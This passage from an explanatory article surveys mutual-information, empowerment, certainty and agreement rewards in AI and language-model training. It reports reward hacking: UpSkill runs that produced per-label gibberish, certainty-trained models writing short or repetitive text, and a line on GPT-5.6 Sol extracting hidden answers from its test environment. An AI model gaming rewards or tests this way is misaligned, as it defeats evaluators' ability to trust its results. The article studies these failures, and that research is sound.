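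Goal revelation is provably never greater than closed-loop empowerment, and never less than a minimum that rises with individual power. Suppose a person has one of four equally likely goals, and is certain to achieve whichever one she has. The outcome would then reveal her goal, which is 2 bits of information, so her empowerment must be at least 2 bits. However, high empowerment does not guarantee that she can achieve anything she wants.

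In one of their examples, an assistant chooses which of two interfaces will respond to a person. The first is a board of seven switches unrelated to her goals, like the panel of ten lamps. The second lets her reach any of four goals. Over three steps, the board gives her 9 bits of empowerment and the second interface gives her 3.70. An assistant that maximizes her empowerment would choose the board, and she could not reach any of the four goals.

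Goal revelation fails in a different way, because it cannot distinguish an interface that works from one that does the opposite. Suppose an interface gives a person whichever of two outcomes she wants 90 per cent of the time and otherwise shows an error. Goal revelation is then 0.9 bits. If someone swaps the two controls and she keeps using them as before, she never gets the outcome she wants, but goal revelation is still 0.9 bits because an observer who knows about the swap can work out what she wanted. This failure comes from the same invariance to relabelling that makes mutual information task-independent.

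These examples don't show how often such results occur, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also generated 50,000 random one-step situations with five outcomes, each a possible goal. Empowerment and the minimum based on individual power tended to rise together, with a rank correlation of 0.58. Empowerment and goal revelation were more closely correlated, but even they picked the same best situation out of 50 only 57.8 per cent of the time. The test included no useless switches or swapped controls, so agreement could be worse in situations that have them.

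The analysis assumes that everyone can observe the full state and that the person has one goal at a time, from a finite list. The minimum based on individual power also requires that no sequence of events achieves two goals at once. If the program uses a model of how the person pursues her goals, the result applies to the real person only as far as that model is accurate.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not claim that any of the three measures would be a safe objective. They propose a separate lower bound on goal revelation that a company could calculate from records of how people use a system. The bound compares how often people achieve the goal they are pursuing with how often they would achieve a goal by chance. If there are ten possible goals, people achieve theirs in 80 per cent of sessions, and the average session achieves two of the ten, then goal revelation is at least 1.2 bits. The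 company would need to know which goal each person was pursuing. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend using the figure only for monitoring, because rewarding a system for it would corrupt the measurement.

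## Mutual information and other internal rewards in language-model training

Researchers have also trained language models with mutual information, either to make their answers more varied or to make them follow written principles. Others reward a model for its own confidence. Neither approach needs an answer key, but confidence is a different quantity from mutual information, and training on it fails in different ways.

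### Text as the state

*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) describes text generation as a reinforcement-learning problem. The state is the text so far, starting with the question. Each action adds a *token* (a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary), and a special token ends the response. The verifiable reward is 1 if the finished text contains a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and every earlier token earns 0. Without discounting, the model's expected return is its probability of answering correctly.

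Empowerment is not useful as a reward in language-model training, because a model that can read everything it has written has the same empowerment in every state. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, its empowerment over the next ten tokens is about 156 bits, regardless of the preceding text. Skill discovery is easier to adapt, since a designer can write a skill label into the prompt.

Training on correctness tends to make a model's attempts alike, which is one reason to want distinct skills. The usual algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several responses to a question and makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. If a model assigns probability 0.7 to the answer being "yes", it maximizes its expected score by always saying "yes", and a second attempt then adds nothing. This matters when a user can try several answers and keep one that works, such as a program that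 passes its tests. The standard measure is *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds 30 per cent of the time, five independent attempts give a pass@5 of 83 per cent, but five copies of one attempt give only 30 per cent.

### UpSkill: one label for each attempt

Shah, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UpSkill*, keep the attempts apart with a skill label. Their team includes Zheng and Eysenbach, and the method adapts the mutual-information approach those two had defended for robots. In the main experiments there are five labels, and training repeats these steps:

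1. Draw a label z at random and put it before the question, for example as "Strategy 3".
2. Generate several responses under that label.
3. For each token, divide its probability under z by its average probability under all five labels, and take the logarithm. The sum over the response is the label reward.
4. Multiply the label reward by a weight and add the reward for a correct answer. Some runs also subtract a penalty for departing from the original model.
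5. Update the model with GRPO.

Afterwards, the model answers each question once under each label.

UpSkill needs no discriminator, because a language model computes the probability of its own text. For a whole response τ to a question x, Bayes's rule gives

ln [p(τ|x,z) / p(τ|x)] = ln p(z|τ,x) − ln p(z)

The right-hand side is the usual skill-discovery reward.

But averaging over labels at every token, as step 3 does, gives a different number. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.8 under its own label and 0.05 under each of the other four. The average is 0.2, so the reward for the token is ln 4, or 1.39 nats. Two such tokens in a row earn 2.77 nats, although the correct value for the pair is 1.59 and, with five equally likely labels, can never exceed ln 5, or 1.61. Shah and colleagues call their reward an estimate of mutual information, but on average it equals or exceeds the true value.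 In one of their runs it averaged 8.05. The model can therefore keep earning reward long after a reader could have identified the label, as long as it would continue the same text differently under the other labels.

### From mutual information to pass@k

The theoretical link between the label and pass@k assumes that the model's behaviour, averaged over the labels, matches the original model's. The average success rate is then unchanged, so pass@k can improve only if the model does better on a question with some labels and worse with others. For example, if the original model solves a problem half the time, two attempts have a 75 per cent chance of producing at least one success. If the model succeeds 90 per cent of the time with one label and 10 per cent with another, the average is still 50 per cent, but one attempt with each label raises that chance to 91 per cent.

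A second assumption connects success to mutual information. It requires each label's success rate to differ from the original by at least η times the distance between their distributions of responses, where η is a positive number. If I is the mutual information between label and response in nats, the labels then achieve at least this share of the possible improvement in pass@k:

1 − exp(−kη²I² / 2c²), where c = k ln k / (k − 1)

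With five labels and the maximum mutual information, the guaranteed share is 80 per cent if η is 1, but only 1.6 per cent if η is 0.1. The proof also gives an upper limit that falls to zero as the mutual information does, so labels that barely affect the response cannot help much.

The guarantee depends on the second assumption, which excludes labels that differ only in style. If five labels produced the same solution in five languages, mutual information would be at its maximum, but all five could have the same success rate, in which case pass@5 would not improve. Shah and colleagues defend the assumption for strategies that "differ in more than just style", but whether training produces such strategies has to be tested experimentally.

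### Results on a puzzle and on word problems

Their first test was an arithmetic puzzle whose answers could not differ in style. A small network received three digits and had to combine two of them in a three-token expression equal to the third. Given 2, 3 and 5, it could write 2 + 3. When trained on correctness alone, the network settled on one expression per problem, so pass@1 and pass@5 were both 79.3 per cent. With the label reward, pass@1 was 39.0 per cent but pass@5 was 89.7 per cent. The network had learned to use different operations for different labels, and for one label it tried only division and remainders.

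On the same puzzle, the researchers got better results with a simpler method that left out the label reward and only penalized departures from the original network. Pass@5 reached 92.7 to 94.4 per cent, and pass@1 stayed above 90 per cent. Adding the label reward to this penalty lowered the best pass@5, though it helped when they started from a weaker network.

They then trained three language models on 2,000 grade-school word problems from a dataset called GSM8K, and tested them on 500 others. These are the results with the highest pass@5 for each kind of training:

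| Model | Training | Pass@1 | Pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | None | 53.4% | 86.0% |
| | Correctness | 58.5% | 89.8% |
| | Correctness and label reward | 64.7% | 93.0% |
| | Label reward and penalty, no answer key | 55.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | None | 77.0% | 90.4% |
| | Correctness | 84.2% | 93.2% |
| | Correctness and label reward | 78.0% | 94.0% |
| | Label reward and penalty, no answer key | 77.6% | 92.8% |
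| R1-Distilled 1.5B | None | 31.2% | 70.4% |
| | Correctness | 36.2% | 75.6% |
| | Correctness and label reward | 20.4% | 60.6% |
| | Label reward and penalty, no answer key | 30.2% | 71.2% |

Variety cannot fully explain Qwen's gain, which looks the most impressive. Qwen's pass@1 rose more than its pass@5, and its five answers agreed on the correct result more often. The runs without an answer key fit the theory better, because the penalty kept pass@1 close to the original while pass@5 made encouraging but modest gains of 4.0 points for Qwen and 2.4 for Llama, or 20 and 12 more problems out of 500.

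The method is also unstable. The table is based on runs that met a minimum standard: correctness had to rise, as did the label reward where it was used. Only 5 of the 12 runs trained with both rewards met this standard, compared with 5 of the 9 trained with correctness alone. Using 10 or 20 labels did not improve pass@k, and the label reward did not improve results on programming problems that the models had not trained on.

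### Inferring the label from style

A model can reveal its label through style alone, just as a simulated ant can reveal its label through its pose. Shah and colleagues report that labels tended to differ in formatting or paraphrase rather than in strategy. In one Qwen model, some labels produced answers in Spanish, Chinese or programming syntax. In a Llama model, one label led to clean step-by-step solutions, another to answers that restated the problem first, and a third to long-winded answers. A fourth led to chaotic answers and a success rate of only 54.6 per cent, compared with 72 to 79 per cent for the others.

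The paper's showcase example is a problem about three people's laundry. Under both labels that the paper prints in full, the model divides 400 by 4, halves 400 and subtracts one result from the other. Under one of these labels, it also uses a letter for the unknown amount.

Style may still affect success, since a model that reasons in Spanish could make different mistakes from one that reasons in English. The GSM8K scores can't separate this effect from a difference in method, because they depend only on final answers. The puzzle provides clearer evidence of distinct strategies, but only because its format allowed no other kind of difference.

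Some runs ended in reward hacking, with the model producing a different kind of gibberish for each label. In one Llama run, the label reward averaged 6.35 over the last 100 steps while only 1 per cent of answers were correct. The researchers also tried to reward differences in meaning. They used a fixed network to convert each response into a list of numbers, then estimated the mutual information between those numbers and the label. With only 30 responses per question, the estimate was too noisy, and Qwen's responses for some labels became incoherent or repetitive.

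### SAMI: written principles in place of labels

A designer can give the label a meaning from the start. In *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information*, Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues (2024) replaced the label with a *constitution*, a short list of principles such as "be concise", and increased the mutual information between constitution and response for a given query. Another language model writes the principles and their opposites. The model being trained then answers each query once under each constitution, and the program calculates how probable every response is under every constitution. Training makes matching pairs of constitution and response more probable relative to mismatched ones.

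SAMI raises a contrastive lower bound on mutual information, similar to InfoNCE, by adjusting the model directly, without a separate reward signal. If there are two constitutions and each response is four times as likely under its own constitution as under the other, the bound is ln(4/2.5) = 0.47 nats, out of a maximum of ln 2 = 0.69.

After three rounds of training, a Mistral 7B model followed the principles better than the original in 66 per cent of comparisons on ordinary requests and 77 per cent on harmful ones, as judged by GPT-4. It also narrowly beat Mistral's own instruction-trained version, with 54 and 57 per cent. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model won 67 per cent of comparisons on principles for summarizing that it had not trained on, so the effect extended beyond the constitutions used in training. *An Exploration of Self-Supervised Mutual Information Alignment for Multi-Task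 Settings* (2024) later compared SAMI with a standard method that learns from pairs of better and worse responses. SAMI won 57.5 per cent of comparisons on following principles, although the training responses came from a stronger model.

Because relabelling leaves mutual information unchanged, a model that wrote long responses when a constitution called for brevity, and short ones when it called for length, would score as well as one that followed the constitution. SAMI avoids this because a pretrained model already tends slightly towards following instructions, and training strengthens that tendency. Fränken and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and warn that optimizing too hard produces gibberish, which they prevent by making only a few updates in the early rounds.

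### Rewards for certainty and agreement

*Certainty-based* rewards, which use no label or constitution, favour responses in which the model concentrates its next-token probability on a few tokens. Intuitor, the method in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), replaces the correctness reward in GRPO with *self-certainty*, the average divergence of the model's next-token probabilities from a uniform distribution. With a four-token vocabulary, equal probabilities score 0, while probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 score 2.08 nats.

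*Agreement-based* rewards compare several responses to the same question. In the simplest version, the model answers 16 times, and every response that gives the most common answer earns a reward of 1. If nine responses give 42 and five give 40, the nine earn the reward, even if 42 is wrong.

Certainty and agreement rewards measure only consistency, so neither is mutual information. UpSkill rewards a model for responses that are consistent within a label but vary across labels. A model that always gave the same response would score highly on both certainty and agreement, but that response would carry no information about the label.

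These rewards help only as far as a model's confidence tracks its accuracy, which varies by task. In *Entropy Centroids as Intrinsic Rewards for Test-Time Scaling*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used self-certainty to choose among finished responses, without training. With Qwen3-14B, this raised accuracy on a coding benchmark from 77.2 to 79.5 per cent, but lowered the score on a benchmark of multi-step tool use from 25.9 to 18.0.

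### Code reasoning: early gains, then collapse

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, compared four certainty rewards with GRPO that used real test cases. The four rewards were self-certainty, low entropy in the next-token probabilities, high probability for the chosen tokens, and a large gap in probability between the two most likely tokens. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 6,753 programming problems and evaluated it on the LiveCodeBench benchmark.

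The certainty rewards were competitive at first. Rewarding low next-token entropy produced a peak score of 16.6 per cent after 30 steps, while GRPO with tests scored 15.4 per cent after 100. Then scores for all four certainty rewards levelled off or declined, and the self-certainty score fell to 9.3 per cent by step 200. Short answers made the model more certain, and its responses shrank from about 7,300 tokens to roughly 1,000 or fewer by step 100, whereas GRPO's remained at about 5,300. In longer runs, three of the rewards had the opposite effect, and the model produced near-certain text that almost filled the 8,192-token limit. Training on self-certainty also raised the model's confidence in both wrong and right programs, so the reward became less useful for distinguishing between them.

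The researchers also tested whether certainty could replace test cases early in training. After 50 steps on self-certainty, 40 steps of GRPO brought the model to 15.1 per cent, about the same as GRPO from the start. After 105 steps on self-certainty, GRPO reached only 12.0 per cent. Two of the other rewards did less lasting damage, and starting GRPO late gave final scores within half a point of starting it early. A short warm-up could reduce the need for test cases, but it did not improve the final model.

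More damagingly, a random reward gave 15.2 per cent on LiveCodeBench, compared with 14.5 for the best certainty reward, in a version of the experiment that allowed longer responses. Random rewards also did better than all four on a mathematics competition. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which meaningless rewards improved some models, apparently by bringing out reasoning patterns they had already learned. Improvement from training without an answer key is therefore weak evidence for a particular internal reward unless the researchers also try a random one. UpSkill's results without an answer key lack that comparison.

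Qwen3-4B was the one clear exception. With that model, self-certainty reached 41.5 per cent on one version of LiveCodeBench, compared with 34.6 for GRPO, and kept its lead until training ended at step 105. The two methods were level on a newer version. Jin and colleagues suggest that a sufficiently capable model can avoid the collapse, but size alone cannot explain the exception, because a 7-billion-parameter coding model deteriorated much as the smallest model had.

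### Sharpening what the model already believes

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why the early gains run out. It shows that certainty and agreement rewards all *sharpen* the model's initial distribution, making its most likely answers even more likely. Whether this helps depends on how often those answers are right.

In a hypothetical set of 100 questions with two possible answers each, a model gives the right answer with probability 0.6 on 60 questions and 0.4 on the other 40, so its accuracy is 52 per cent. If a majority-vote reward makes it always give the answer it already gave more often, accuracy rises to 60 per cent, although the model has learned nothing new. Its pass@5 falls from 96 to 60 per cent, because it now gets the other 40 questions wrong every time.

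He and colleagues found, in experiments mostly on mathematics, that performance rose and then fell with every such method. They conclude that the timing of the collapse depends on the model's initial knowledge and not on engineering choices, and propose using that timing to predict how much a model would gain from ordinary reinforcement learning. But Jin and colleagues found that sampling fewer responses per question slowed the collapse, so engineering choices have some influence.

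The two groups also differ on whether training on a small set of questions is safe. He et al. found that it avoided collapse, even when the model's initial answers were all wrong, and they recommend it for adapting a model to a narrow set of problems. Jin et al. found that training on 279 programming problems only delayed the decline, and self-certainty fell from 16 to 10 per cent. Mathematical answers are short and easy to compare, which may explain some of the difference.

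### Compared with verifiable rewards

| Reward | What training requires | How a model can score highly without being useful |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable check | Answer keys or test cases | Exploit a flaw in the check |
| Mutual information with a label | The probability of each response under every label | Give each label its own style or its own gibberish |
| Mutual information with principles | Written principles and responses to them | Produce gibberish that still depends on the principles |
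| Certainty | The model's own token probabilities | Write short or repetitive text |
| Agreement | Many responses and a way to match their answers | Agree on a wrong answer |

Internal rewards are attractive mainly because checking a model's output takes a lot of work. Somebody has to write the reference answers or tests, and running model-written code safely requires an isolated environment. He and colleagues add that reliable answers become harder to obtain as models approach or surpass human experts. Measuring certainty takes almost no extra computation, since the model computes its token probabilities anyway. Measuring agreement takes more, and it works best with short answers because two correct programs may look quite different.

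A program can calculate certainty or mutual information for any text, including essays and advice that have no answer key. But most of the experiments used mathematics or code, where researchers could check the results. SAMI is the exception, and its evaluation relied on another language model's judgement. UpSkill can train a model without an answer key, but pass@k is useful only if someone can afterwards recognize the correct attempt among the five.

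Verifiable rewards can be gamed too, as METR found when GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden answers from its test environment. Such gaming requires a flaw in the check, which a designer can repair once they find it. With a certainty reward, the model being trained produces its own score, so it can raise its reward simply by becoming more confident. He and colleagues consider rewards based on something outside the model's confidence more promising. In one example they describe, a model reasons before predicting the next token of an existing text and is rewarded for how much the reasoning improves the prediction. This resembles information gain and needs no human labels, but the prediction is checked against the actual next token in the text.
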